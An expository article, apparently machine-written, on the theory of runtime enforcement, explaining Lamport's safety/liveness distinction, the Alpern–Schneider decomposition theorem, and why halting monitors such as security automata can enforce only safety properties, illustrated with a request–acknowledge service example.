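# Why runtime enforcement can guarantee safety properties but not liveness

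## Executions, requirements and monitors: the terms and the question

Runtime enforcement is a way of keeping a program within set rules while it runs. A separate mechanism, the monitor, receives each action the program attempts and can step in before the action takes effect. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) point out in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that firewalls, operating systems and virtual machines all do this. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, extends the theory of runtime enforcement to language-model agents that send email, move money and edit files.

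The best-known result in the theory of runtime enforcement, put simply, is that a monitor can guarantee that something bad never happens but cannot guarantee that something good eventually does. This is true of monitors that can only halt a program, but false of some stronger monitors. Explaining why requires a few terms, most of which come from work in the 1970s and 1980s on proving concurrent programs correct.

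### Traces, prefixes and properties

A trace, or execution, is the sequence of states or actions that a system produces. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, use infinite sequences of states, in which each state results from one indivisible action in the state before. Ligatti and colleagues record the actions instead and allow finite sequences too. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) had considered only finite runs because every real machine is eventually switched off, but they acknowledged that this excluded interesting requirements, such as termination. An infinite sequence is the simplest model of a system with no planned last step, such as a server.

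A prefix is a finite initial part of a trace. At any moment during a run, a monitor has received only a prefix.

Consider a service whose traces consist of four events. A `req` is a client's request, an `ack` is the service's answer, `bad` is some forbidden act (deleting a customer's records, say), and `idle` is a step in which nothing of interest happens. The service has two requirements:

- R1: `bad` never happens.
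- R2: an `ack` eventually follows every `req`.

One `ack` answers all outstanding requests, so none remain after `req req ack`. A trace violates R2 exactly when it contains a `req` with no later `ack`.

A property is a set of traces, and a trace satisfies the property if it belongs to the set. R1 is the set of traces without `bad`. Membership must depend on the individual trace alone, which excludes some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives information flow as an example. Whether an output leaks a secret depends on what the output would have been in other runs with other secrets, and a mechanism that follows a single run cannot observe those other runs. R1 and R2 are both properties, so any difficulty with R2 must have another cause.

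### Lamport's distinction

The distinction between requirements like R1 and those like R2 goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Lamport wanted machine-checkable proofs for programs that run several processes at once, which have too many possible orderings to test exhaustively. The paper says that a safety property states that "something will not happen", and a liveness property that "something must happen". The now familiar phrases "bad thing" and "good thing" do not appear in those definitions. Alpern and Schneider use both phrases and sensibly keep them in quotation marks, since "bad" means only whatever the requirement rules out.

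*A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes safety and liveness as generalisations of two properties that Robert Floyd had proved about single-process programs in 1967: that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms should ever stop, so Lamport needed more general properties. The names came from Petri nets, a formalism for concurrent systems, where they mean something different.

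One of Lamport's examples from 1977 is a producer that puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* messages, and a consumer that takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer stays between 0 and *b*. Lamport proved it by showing that a suitable condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. The liveness property is that sending and receiving never cease, so the counts of messages sent and received grow without limit. Proving this required the extra assumption that every process that has not halted takes infinitely many steps. Without that assumption, there are executions in which the consumer freezes and the buffer stays full. The safety property still holds in these executions. Likewise, a service that freezes after a `req` violates R2 but not R1.

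R2 has a form common in this literature. Lamport wrote it as the relation "A leads to B", meaning that an execution that reaches a state where A is true will later reach one where B is true. Alpern and Schneider call the special case of requests and answers "guaranteed service".

The tutorial page *Safety versus Liveness* gives a rough test for telling the two kinds of property apart, which is enough for now; exact definitions did not appear until 1984 and 1985. If an execution violates a safety property, a finite portion of it is enough to show the violation, but for a liveness property one may need the entire, possibly infinite, execution. For example, the prefix `req idle bad` shows that the service violates R1. The prefix `req idle idle` does not show whether the service satisfies R2, even if a thousand more `idle` steps follow.

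### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, can express such requirements compactly. Its formulas describe a trace from some position onwards, and three of its operators matter here.

"Always φ" (written □φ) is true at a position if φ holds there and at every later position. "Eventually φ" (◇φ) is true if φ holds there or at some later position. "φ until ψ" is true if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one. In symbols, the two requirements are:

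- R1 = □ ¬`bad`
- R2 = □ (`req` → ◇ `ack`)

A plain ◇`ack` requires only one answer, so an observer who has seen it can stop watching. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) make this point in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* about reaching a good state. R2 nests ◇`ack` under "always", so the next `req` must be answered too.

In ordinary English, "no answers until there is a request" seems only to forbid answers before a request. In the standard, strong reading that Amjad and colleagues adopt, the formula (¬`ack`) until `req` also requires a request to arrive eventually. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a requirement that combines safety, which rules something out, with liveness, which requires something to happen eventually.

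### Checking, watching and intervening

An engineer can check the service before it runs. Model checking takes a mathematical model of a system and decides whether a property holds on all of the model's infinite executions (Bollig, 2026, *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes). Model checking can settle R2. If an execution of the model can enter a loop of `idle` steps with a request outstanding and never leave, the checker can find that loop. If every execution of the model answers every request, R2 holds. The model has to be accurate, though. If it leaves details open, it may include executions that the real system never produces, and Bollig warns that the verdict can then be misleading.

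Runtime verification does not need a model. A monitor reads the execution step by step and reports "true", "false" or "undecided so far". It only detects violations, and the computer scientist Leucker notes that it typically does nothing to the program's execution when it finds one. On `req idle bad`, the monitor reports the violation after the records are gone.

Runtime enforcement extends runtime verification with the power to intervene, which is why Falcone recommends it in *You Should Better Enforce than Verify*. An enforcing monitor receives the action `bad` before the program executes it. Ligatti and colleagues therefore model the monitor as a transformer whose input is the sequence of actions the program tries to execute and whose output is the sequence the outside world observes. Schneider calls this program the target, and it can be anything from a single software object to an entire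 system. Some monitors can only let an action pass or halt the target. Others can also suppress individual actions or insert their own.

Schneider restricts the term "execution monitoring" to mechanisms that rely only on the steps the target has taken so far. This excludes compilers and theorem provers, which analyse the program text and can deduce facts about all possible runs. Schneider observed in 2000 that such knowledge of possible futures makes an enforcement mechanism stronger, though how much stronger was then an open question.

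### Soundness and transparency

Two conditions together define what it means for a monitor to enforce a property.

- Soundness: every trace that leaves the monitor satisfies the property.
- Transparency: a trace that already satisfies the property passes through unchanged.

A monitor can be sound and still useless. Suppose it discards everything the target does and outputs `idle` forever. Its output contains no `bad`, so R1 holds, and no `req`, so R2 holds too because there is nothing to answer. A monitor that outputs `req ack` over and over forever also satisfies both, regardless of what the real clients requested. In their 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues call soundness without transparency "conservative" enforcement, and observe that an automaton free to output one fixed stream, or nothing at all, can enforce any property in this sense. This assumes the property allows at least one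 trace. Transparency alone is just as easy to achieve, because a monitor that outputs every action unchanged is transparent. The question is hard only when the monitor must be both sound and transparent.

The requirement that a monitor leave valid runs unchanged can be defined in three ways. The strictest, which Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, requires the monitor to release each action of a valid run before it considers the next one. This is the right standard for an interactive program that must wait for a result before it can continue. A looser definition requires only that the complete output match the complete input. The loosest accepts any output with the same meaning, so closing a file once can replace closing it twice. A monitor that holds an action back and releases it later can satisfy the two looser definitions but not the strictest.

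For an invalid run, all of these versions require only that the monitor's output be valid. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) adds a stricter requirement by describing transparency as the minimal necessary intervention, which rules out redundant edits and insertions. "Soundness" also has a second meaning, for monitors that only watch. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), a monitor is sound if its "yes" or "no" is correct for every infinite continuation of what it has read. This condition applies to the monitor's verdicts and doesn't constrain what the target does next.

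### Counting a run that stops

If the service emits `req` and the monitor then halts the service, whether the run violates R2 depends on how one treats a halted run.

Alpern and Schneider use only infinite traces, so they extend a terminating run by repeating its final state forever. The service's final state has a request outstanding and no `ack` ever comes, so R2 fails. Schneider in 2000 and Ligatti and colleagues in 2005 instead treat the halted run as a finite trace. The trace `req` contains a request with no answer after it, so R2, read in the ordinary way, fails again. The two approaches agree because a repeated final state corresponds to no further events. Ligatti and colleagues use that correspondence to match their definitions to the older ones.

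The answer differs under other conventions. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues (2003), in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, studied hardware simulations, which often stop before the circuit has finished what it was doing. An "eventually" may then be unmet only because the test was too short. They distinguish a weak view, which resolves every doubt in the formula's favour, a strong view, which resolves every doubt against it, and a neutral view, which is the ordinary reading of finite traces. A hardware reset fits the weak view because it cancels all outstanding obligations. Under Ray's rule for agents, a blocked action counts as a step with no effect, and a run is safe as long as it contains no bad prefix, meaning a prefix after which violation is certain. Ray applies the rule only to safety properties. If applied to R2, which has no bad prefixes, it would classify every halted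 run as safe.

| Counting rule | R2 if the halt comes after `req` | R2 if the halt comes after `req ack` |
|---|---|---|
| Final state repeated forever (Alpern and Schneider) | violated | satisfied |
| Finite trace, neutral view | violated | satisfied |
| Finite trace, weak view | satisfied | satisfied |
| Finite trace, strong view | violated | violated |
| Bad prefixes only (Ray's rule, stretched to R2) | satisfied | satisfied |

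The strong view is too strict for enforcement. No finite trace can prove an "always", so even R1 would fail on every halted run. The weak view is too lenient, because a monitor could fulfil the service's duty to its clients by shutting the service down. If a monitor halts the service for good while a request is pending, the client never gets an answer, and under the neutral view this is a violation. We therefore treat a halted run as a completed finite trace. Amjad and colleagues insist on distinguishing this from a finite observation of a run still in progress: `req idle` leaves R2 open as an observation but violates it as a completed trace.

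If a trace contains no `bad`, neither does any prefix of it, so halting never causes a violation of R1. But a halt after `req` turns a run that might still have satisfied R2 into one that certainly violates it.

### The question

At each step, an enforcing monitor has the prefix so far and a proposed action, and it must decide what to output. For R1, it only needs to check whether the next action is `bad`. For R2, the prefix `req idle idle idle` could come from a slow service that will answer on the next step or from a broken one that never will. Transparency forbids the monitor from interfering with the slow service, and soundness forbids it from letting the broken one continue unchanged. For which properties can a monitor be both sound and transparent on every trace? What abilities or information would it need, beyond reading the past and halting the target, to enforce R2?

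## 1985–1987: every property splits into a safety part and a liveness part

Lamport gave an exact definition of safety in lecture notes in 1984. A year later, Alpern and Schneider published a paper that defined liveness and adjusted the definition of safety. Lamport's definition worked only for properties that ignore repetitions of a state. It excluded, for example, the requirement that a variable change its value at every step, which Alpern and Schneider thought should count as safety.

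### The two definitions

Let *t* be an infinite trace, *u* a finite prefix and *w* an infinite continuation, so that *uw* is the trace that starts with *u* and continues with *w*.

- *P* is a safety property if every trace *t* that violates *P* has a prefix *u* such that *uw* violates *P* for every *w*.
- *P* is a liveness property if for every finite *u* there is some *w* such that *uw* satisfies *P*.

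A violation of a safety property happens at some identifiable step, and nothing that comes later can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied no matter what has happened so far.

R1 (`bad` never happens) is a safety property, because any trace that violates it contains a `bad`, which no continuation can remove. R2 (an `ack` eventually follows every `req`) is a liveness property, because adding an `ack` and then `idle` forever to any prefix satisfies it. The combination of R1 and R2 is neither. It is not a liveness property, because no continuation of the prefix `bad` satisfies both requirements. It is not a safety property, because the trace `req` followed by `idle` forever violates it, even though every prefix of that trace has a continuation that satisfies both requirements.

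The definitions require a bad thing to occur at a definite step, but a good thing need not. Alpern and Schneider's example is starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often, so no single step can achieve it. Likewise, no single `ack` permanently satisfies R2.

Alpern and Schneider argued that no looser definition of liveness could be right, because if some prefix had no valid continuation, that prefix would itself be a bad thing, and the property would be at least partly about safety. They also considered two narrower definitions and rejected both. "Absolute liveness", proposed by the computer scientist Sistla, requires that a valid trace stay valid whatever finite prefix is put in front of it. R2 fails that test because `idle` forever is valid, but `req` followed by `idle` forever is not. "Uniform liveness" requires a single continuation that makes every prefix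 valid. R2 passes, since `ack` followed by `idle` forever always works. But suppose a rule says that a trace starting with `req` must eventually consist only of `ack`, while any other trace must eventually contain no more of them. Every prefix has a valid continuation, but which one depends on the first event, so the rule fails uniform liveness. Alpern and Schneider thought such a rule plainly demanded a good thing. They conceded that they could not prove their own definition correct, because "good thing" has no exact meaning.

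### Prefixes as neighbourhoods

The proof of the decomposition theorem uses topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness. Alpern and Schneider credit the idea to Gordon Plotkin. A topology on a set is a choice of which subsets count as open, and the proof uses the following choice.

For each finite prefix *u*, the set of all infinite traces that begin with *u* is a basic open set. For example, the prefix `req idle` gives the set of all traces whose first two events are `req` and `idle`. An open set is any union of basic open sets. A set is closed if the traces outside it form an open set, and dense if it shares at least one trace with every nonempty open set.

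The same topology can be defined by a distance between traces. Amjad and colleagues define the distance between two different traces as 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the number of events on which they agree before they first differ. Traces that agree for two events and then differ are 1/4 apart. Traces that agree for a thousand events are very close, even if only one of them goes on to violate the requirement.

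Safety properties are exactly the closed sets. If *P* is a safety property, each trace that violates *P* has a bad prefix, and every trace in the basic open set of that prefix also violates *P*. The violating traces therefore form a union of basic open sets, which is open, so *P* is closed. Conversely, if *P* is closed, the violating traces form an open set, so each of them lies in a basic open set that contains only violations. The prefix that defines that set is bad, so *P* is a safety property.

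Liveness properties are exactly the dense sets. Every nonempty open set contains a basic open set, so *P* is dense exactly when it contains a trace from each basic open set. Each basic open set consists of all continuations of some finite prefix, so *P* is dense exactly when every finite prefix has a continuation that satisfies *P*, which is the definition of liveness.

R2 is not a closed set. The traces `req ack …`, `req idle ack …`, `req idle idle ack …` and so on, each ending in `idle` forever, all satisfy R2. They get arbitrarily close to the trace `req` followed by `idle` forever, which violates R2. A closed set contains every trace that its members approach in this way. R1 is closed because its members cannot get arbitrarily close to a trace that violates it. For example, if the first `bad` in a trace is its fifth event, that trace agrees with any trace in R1 for at most four events,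 so it is at least 1/16 away from all of them.

Some facts about combining properties now follow from elementary topology. The union and intersection of two safety properties are also safety properties. The union of two liveness properties is a liveness property, but their intersection may not be. The set of all traces, which requires nothing, is the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property.

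### The theorem and its proof

Theorem (Alpern and Schneider, 1985): every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The safety part is the closure of *P*, written cl(*P*), which is the smallest safety property that contains *P*. It exists because any intersection of closed sets is closed, so intersecting all the safety properties that contain *P* gives another safety property. In *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, Manolios and Trefler (2003) describe cl(*P*) as the set of traces for which every finite prefix is also a prefix of some trace in *P*. These are the traces that no finite observation can show to be outside *P*.

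The liveness part, *L*, contains every trace except those that the closure added:

*L* = ¬(cl(*P*) − *P*) = *P* ∪ ¬cl(*P*)

The two parts intersect in *P*. A trace in both cl(*P*) and *L* lies in cl(*P*), so it cannot be in ¬cl(*P*) and must be in *P*. Conversely, every trace in *P* is in both. In symbols:

cl(*P*) ∩ *L* = (cl(*P*) ∩ *P*) ∪ (cl(*P*) ∩ ¬cl(*P*)) = *P* ∪ ∅ = *P*

It remains to show that *L* is dense. Suppose it is not. Then some nonempty open set *O* is disjoint from *L*, so *O* lies inside cl(*P*) − *P*. The set cl(*P*) − *O* therefore contains *P*. It is also closed, because it is the intersection of two closed sets, cl(*P*) and the complement of *O*. So cl(*P*) − *O* is a safety property that contains *P* and is smaller than cl(*P*), which contradicts the choice of cl(*P*) as the smallest safety property containing *P*.

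The same conclusion follows without topology, because every prefix *u* has a continuation in *L*. If some continuation of *u* satisfies *P*, it is in *L*, since *L* contains *P*. If none does, *u* is a bad prefix for *P*, so all its continuations lie outside cl(*P*) and are therefore in *L*.

### The service again

Let *P* be the combination of R1 and R2. A prefix that contains `bad` has no continuation in *P*, but any other prefix can be completed with an `ack` followed by `idle` forever. So a trace is in cl(*P*) exactly when none of its prefixes contains `bad`, which means the closure is R1.

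The closure added the traces that contain no `bad` but leave some `req` unanswered. *L* contains all other traces, which are the traces where `bad` occurs or an `ack` follows every `req`. Oddly, a trace can satisfy *L* by containing the forbidden `bad`. The decomposition is not unique, since R2 could replace *L*: R2 is a liveness property, and its intersection with R1 is also *P*.

| Trace | R1 = cl(*P*) | *L* | R2 | *P* |
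|---|---|---|---|---|
| `req ack`, then `idle` forever | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `req`, then `idle` forever | yes | no | no | no |
| `req bad`, then `idle` forever | no | yes | no | no |
| `bad`, then `idle` forever | no | yes | yes | no |

*L* and R2 disagree only on traces like `req bad idle …`, which R1 already excludes. Manolios and Trefler prove that in any split of *P* into a safety property and another property, the safety property contains cl(*P*) and the other property lies inside *L*. The 1985 construction therefore puts as much of the requirement as possible into the safety part. They recommend this for verification, where safety properties are often easier to check.

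"Until" works the same way. The formula (¬`ack`) until `req` requires a `req` with no `ack` before it. A prefix is beyond repair only if it contains an `ack` with no earlier `req`, so the closure is "no `ack` comes before the first `req`". The closure adds exactly the traces in which neither event ever happens. *L* excludes those traces, so it is "a `req` or an `ack` eventually happens". The simpler property "a `req` eventually happens", which Alpern and Schneider name, would also work.

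Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck (1985) classified "until" as liveness, in a scheme based on the inference rules of temporal logic. In *Recognizing safety and liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1987) object that an early `ack` is a bad thing, so the property has an element of safety. Their classification is more useful for building a monitor, because a monitor can report an early `ack` when it happens.

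### Two liveness properties also suffice

The second theorem in the 1985 paper is that every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, if traces can contain at least two different states. This seems to undermine the first theorem.

To prove this, let *A* be the set of traces that from some point on consist only of `idle`, and *B* the set of those that from some point on consist only of `ack`. Both are liveness properties, because any finite prefix can be extended to a trace in either set. Adding traces to a liveness property leaves it a liveness property, so *P* ∪ *A* and *P* ∪ *B* are liveness properties too. No trace is in both *A* and *B*, so any trace in both unions must be in *P*, which makes *P* their intersection.

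Applied to R1, the recipe gives "`bad` never happens, or the trace ends in `idle` forever" and "`bad` never happens, or the trace ends in `ack` forever". Neither has a bad prefix, because after a `bad`, a trace can still satisfy either one. It cannot satisfy both, so their conjunction is exactly R1, a pure safety property.

The distinction still holds because "safety" and "liveness" describe sets of traces, not ways of writing a requirement down. R1 is a closed set that is not dense, however one writes it. A monitor for R1 can still report a violation at the first `bad`, whereas a monitor that checked the two liveness properties separately could never establish that either had failed. The theorem shows that the intersection of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property. Any finite trace can be extended to satisfy either one, but there may be no extension that satisfies both.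 Alpern and Schneider record in a footnote that Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness for this reason. He had already proved the two-liveness result for properties expressible in temporal logic.

The second theorem also depends on how one models runs that stop. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a study of secure compilation, allows finished traces, which are finite and cannot be extended. A dense set in that model must contain every finished trace, so any two dense sets overlap, and the construction with *A* and *B* fails for any property that rules out some finished trace. Every property still splits into a safety part and a dense part, but "event *e* eventually happens" is no longer dense, because a run that finishes without *e* can never satisfy it. Its safety part covers runs that finish, and its dense part covers runs that never do. A monitor that halts the service after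 a `req` causes the same kind of permanent failure. If a finite trace also counts as a prefix that longer traces extend, R2 remains a liveness property.

### The automaton version and proof methods

The 1985 theorem covers arbitrary sets of traces, but engineers need the two parts in a form that a tool can use. In 1987 Alpern and Schneider showed how to construct both parts for properties specified by Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite trace and accepts it if it can pass through accepting states infinitely often. It rejects the trace if it has no transition for the next event.

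The machine for the service needs only two states. It is in *clear* when no request is outstanding and in *waiting* when at least one is. A `req` takes it to *waiting*, an `ack` takes it to *clear*, and an `idle` leaves it where it is. Neither state has a transition for `bad`, and only *clear* is accepting. The machine rejects a trace either because `bad` occurs or because the machine stays in *waiting* forever, so it accepts exactly the traces that satisfy both R1 and R2.

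The safety part comes from deleting every state that can't reach an accepting state (this example has none) and making all remaining states accepting. The machine can then reject only by running into a missing transition, and the service's machine accepts exactly R1. The liveness part comes from taking the original machine and sending every missing transition to a new accepting state that the machine never leaves. Since `bad` now leads to permanent acceptance, the machine accepts a trace if `bad` occurs or an `ack` follows every `req`, which is *L* again. This liveness construction works when each event leads to at most one next state, and other machines need a more elaborate one.

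Provided the deletion step has been done, the closed machine can also be used to test whether the original specifies a safety property or a liveness property. The property is safety if both machines accept the same traces, and liveness if the closed machine accepts every trace.

Alpern and Schneider illustrate their construction with total correctness, which requires a program started in a suitable state to stop with a right answer. The construction splits total correctness into partial correctness (the program never stops with a wrong answer) and termination. Lamport had generalised these two properties, which came from Floyd, into safety and liveness.

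The 1987 paper also explains why safety and liveness properties require different proofs, a difference previously known only from experience. To prove that a program satisfies the specification, one must rule out both ways the machine can reject.

Proving that a program never leads to a missing transition requires an invariant argument. The proof assigns a condition on the program to each state of the machine. It then shows that the condition holds whenever the machine enters that state, and that no step of the program from there leads to a missing transition. For the service, this means showing that no reachable step performs `bad`.

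Proving that the machine can't stay in non-accepting states forever takes a well-founded argument. One finds a quantity, usually a natural number, that stays above zero and decreases with every program step while the machine is in those states. Natural numbers can't decrease forever, so the machine must eventually leave. For the service, the quantity could be an upper bound on the number of steps before the next `ack`.

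A closed machine has no non-accepting states, so invariants are enough to prove a safety property. Proving a liveness property requires both a decreasing quantity and invariants that connect the program's state with the machine's. Alpern and Schneider proved this for machines in which each event leads to at most one next state, and they cite later work that extends the approach to the rest.

A monitor that only reads events can use them to determine whether the machine is in *clear* or *waiting*, but not how many steps remain before the next `ack`, because that depends on what the program does in the future.

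### Later proofs and generalisations

Amjad and colleagues proved the theorem again in 2026 by starting from the opposite question of which traces a finite observation can confirm. They call the set of such traces in *P* the guarantee kernel of *P*. The kernel of "an `ack` eventually happens" is the whole property, while the kernel of R1 is empty because no finite observation can confirm that something never happens.

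Every property *P* is the union of its kernel, which finite observation always confirms, and a remainder, which finite observation never confirms. The remainder's own kernel is empty because any prefix that guaranteed membership in the remainder would also guarantee membership in *P*, so its continuations would belong to the kernel of *P* instead.

The 1985 theorem follows from applying the result to the violations of *P* and then negating both pieces. A violation of the service's combined requirement is a trace in which `bad` occurs or some `req` goes unanswered. A finite prefix confirms the violation exactly when `bad` occurs. The remaining violations are traces without `bad` in which some `req` goes unanswered. Negating the two pieces gives R1 and *L*, the same pair as before.

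Amjad and colleagues checked all of their definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The scripts run to more than 2,900 lines and also cover a classification of which properties one can usefully monitor. Friedrich had already proved the theorem in Isabelle in 2004, in *Theory LList_Topology*, for three kinds of trace space: infinite traces only, finite and infinite traces together, and finite and infinite traces without the empty trace. Including finite traces matters for enforcement because a monitor may cut a run short.

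In *Another Glance at the Alpern-Schneider Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, Gumm showed that the theorem needs very little of its original setting. One can replace prefixes with other kinds of finite evidence and still get a decomposition. One of Gumm's examples uses only pairs of successive states, which corresponds to an observer who remembers only the previous event. The "safety" part consists of forbidden pairs, and the other part, which Gumm calls progress, must allow every pair somewhere. For this observer, "no `ack` before the first `req`" has no safety content, because after an initial `req` every pair of events can occur. The line between safety and liveness therefore depends on what the observer remembers, and the usual definitions assume an observer who remembers the whole prefix.

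In *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç extended the theorem to properties that assign each trace a value instead of a yes or no. The value of a trace is the smaller of the values assigned by a safety property and a liveness property. In one of their examples, the safety part checks that the longest response time stays within a limit, and the liveness part tracks the average response time as long as the limit holds.

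### From sets of traces to monitors

For a monitor that only observes, the theorem divides violations into two groups. A trace outside cl(*P*) has a bad prefix, so a monitor that recognises bad prefixes reports the violation after finitely many steps. A trace in cl(*P*) but not in *P* has no bad prefix, so no monitor can establish the violation after finitely many steps. In the service, a monitor can detect every `bad` but can never establish that a `req` will go unanswered.

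Recognising bad prefixes is a separate problem. The theorem covers arbitrary sets of traces, including some for which no program could decide whether a prefix is bad. If the property is given as a Büchi automaton, a monitor can recognise bad prefixes by running the closed machine and raising an alarm when it has no transition for the next step. Schneider's security automata use the same idea, but halt the target at that point.

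A monitor built from the safety part must use the safety part of the whole requirement, which can be stricter than the safety clauses alone. Suppose that, during maintenance, an operator adds rule R3, which forbids `ack`. R3 is a safety property and R2 is a liveness property, but together they also forbid `req`, because nothing could ever answer it. A monitor that checks only R3 lets the first `req` through, after which no continuation satisfies both rules. The closure of the combined requirement is "neither `req` nor `ack` happens", and a monitor that enforces this would stop the `req`.

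Dederichs and Weber complained that Alpern and Schneider's definitions permit this kind of anomaly, in which a liveness property implicitly rules out finite behaviour. The reply, *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View*, accepts that most reasonable specifications avoid it. Abadi and Lamport call such specifications machine closed, meaning that any prefix the safety part allows can be extended to satisfy the whole specification. R1 with R2 is machine closed, but R3 with R2 is not. The textbook *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) also warns that testing the two parts independently sometimes causes problems.

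The definitions also don't account for who controls each event. For example, the requirement that a new `req` eventually follow every `ack` is a liveness property under the 1985 definition. But clients send the requests, and the service can't force them to. The service can be sure of meeting the requirement only by never sending an `ack`, so from its side the requirement amounts to a safety property. *Reactive Safety* (2011) defines safety for such open systems, in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. More properties count as safety under this definition than under the classic one.

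The theorem is about which traces belong to a property, but an enforcing monitor can change the trace. A monitor that reads the prefix `req idle idle` can't yet determine whether the trace satisfies R2, but the proof doesn't rule out the monitor sending an `ack` itself. How much of R2 a monitor can enforce depends on which changes it may make, and a monitor that can only halt the target has the fewest options.

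## 1989–2006: monitors that can only halt enforce safety properties and nothing more

The limit on halting monitors first appeared in research on security kernels. A security kernel is a small component of an operating system that controls every access to protected data, so the data stays secret even if the rest of the software is faulty or malicious. At a symposium in Glasgow in 1986, John Rushby asked whether the same design could guarantee safety as well as security. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that a kernel can prevent certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something it should not. It cannot prevent faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should, because it influences other software mainly by withholding facilities. For example, a program can't send a message if the kernel provides no way to send one, but providing a way does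 not make the program send anything.

Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's formal condition for a kernel to maintain a requirement *P*:

∀α ∈ op\*: *P*(α)

Here op\* is the set of all finite sequences of operations inside or outside the kernel. *P* has to hold for every sequence, including those in which the software outside the kernel does nothing useful. R2 (an `ack` eventually follows every `req`) fails this condition because one of the sequences is `req` alone.

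Ammann's small kernel is far easier to check rigorously than the whole traffic-light controller, whose source code can exceed 10 megabytes. Its rules include that at least one of any two conflicting directions shows red, and that a light stays yellow for at least the time set by the traffic engineer before it turns red. Lights that stay red in every direction forever satisfy both rules. Ammann accepts this, noting that a kernel does not address whether the controller does its job. A kernel can also enforce a requirement only if it controls every variable the requirement mentions, so it cannot guarantee that drivers stop at a red light.

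Schneider later pointed out that Rushby's argument was informal and tied to the operations a kernel provides. The 2000 paper replaced it with an argument about any mechanism that watches a target's steps and halts the target before a violation.

### Three conditions on a halting monitor

Schneider starts from a notion broader than a property. A security policy accepts or rejects a target's entire set of possible executions. If a halting monitor can enforce the policy, three conditions hold:

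- The policy judges single executions. There is a test for individual executions, and a target satisfies the policy exactly when all its executions pass.
- Rejected prefixes stay rejected. If a finite execution *u* fails the test, so does every continuation *uw*.
- Every rejection comes after finitely many steps. If an execution fails the test, so does one of its finite prefixes.

A monitor observes only the execution in progress, so it has to judge each execution on its own. McLean proved in 1994 that restrictions on information flow cannot be judged this way. Suppose a target has two variables, *x* and *y*, and its executions include every combination of their values. Someone who learns *x* learns nothing about *y*. Now remove every execution in which the two values differ. The remaining executions all belonged to the original, acceptable set, but anyone who learns *x* now also learns *y*.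 No test of individual executions can accept the first set and reject the second. Schneider notes that monitors advertised as preventing information flow enforce a stricter policy that rules it out.

If a halting monitor must reject an execution, it must also reject every extension of that execution. Suppose the policy rejects *u* but accepts some longer execution *uw*. The monitor can't allow *u* and wait for *w*, since the target might stop right after *u*. It has to prevent *u*, which prevents *uw* as well. Any rejection must also come after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to halt the target at a particular step.

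Together these conditions make the policy a safety property. If a trace fails the test, some finite prefix of it also fails, and so does every continuation of that prefix. Every violating trace therefore has a bad prefix, as the definition of safety requires.

### Why a halting monitor cannot enforce anything else

The same limit follows directly from soundness and transparency, the two requirements that Ligatti and colleagues use. Suppose that *P* is not a safety property but some halting monitor enforces it.

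1. Since *P* is not a safety property, there is a trace *t* that violates *P* even though every finite prefix of *t* has a continuation that satisfies *P*.
2. Take any finite prefix *u* of *t*, and choose a continuation *w* such that *uw* satisfies *P*. If the target produces *uw*, transparency requires the monitor to pass all of it. The monitor therefore does not halt the target at any point in *u*.
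3. If the target produces *t* instead, the monitor receives the same events up to the end of *u*. Its decisions depend only on the events so far, so it does not halt the target in *u* this time either.
4. This holds for every finite prefix of *t*, however long. The monitor therefore never halts the target on *t*, and it passes the whole trace.
5. But *t* violates *P*, so the monitor is not sound, which contradicts the assumption that it enforces *P*.

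For R2, let *t* be `req` followed by `idle` forever. The monitor must pass `req` and every `idle` after it, because an `ack` could always come next. It can therefore never halt the service, even though the request is never answered.

Breaking transparency at that point would not help, because halting with a request outstanding also violates R2. Only an `ack` can make the trace satisfy R2, and a halting monitor can't produce one. A sound halting monitor for R2 must therefore stop the service before its first `req`. This enforces "`req` never happens", a safety property stricter than R2, and prevents the service from serving any client.

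The argument depends on the third step, in which the monitor's decisions rest only on the past. If a monitor could predict which requests the service would never answer, it could stop the service just before the first of them. Schneider's definition excludes monitors that use such predictions.

The argument is shorter if finite runs count as executions. The monitor must allow `req` because `req ack` is valid, but if the service then stops by itself, the monitor has allowed an invalid trace. Ligatti and colleagues state that a halting monitor can't enforce a property if some invalid execution is a prefix of a valid one.

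This limit has a small exception if transparency requires only that the output have the same meaning as the input. Suppose that locking a file and then unlocking it is equivalent to doing nothing, however often it happens, and that the property allows only complete lock–unlock pairs. This is not a safety property, because `lock` is invalid but `lock unlock` is valid. Yet a monitor can enforce it by halting the target before its first action, since every valid run is equivalent to an empty one. Ligatti and colleagues give an exact condition for such exceptions, which they think are probably uncommon in practice.

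### Security automata

A monitor can enforce most safety properties just by halting its target. Before releasing each action, the monitor checks whether the trace so far would still be valid with that action added, and halts the target if not. A valid trace has no invalid prefix, so it passes unchanged. The monitor cuts off an invalid trace just before the first action that would make the output invalid. If the monitor never halts the target, every prefix of the output is valid, so for a safety property the whole output is valid.

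Schneider specifies these monitors with security automata. A security automaton has:

- a set of states, which may be infinite but must be countable
- a set of initial states
- a set of input symbols, which represent the target's steps
- a transition function, which gives the possible next states for each state and input symbol.

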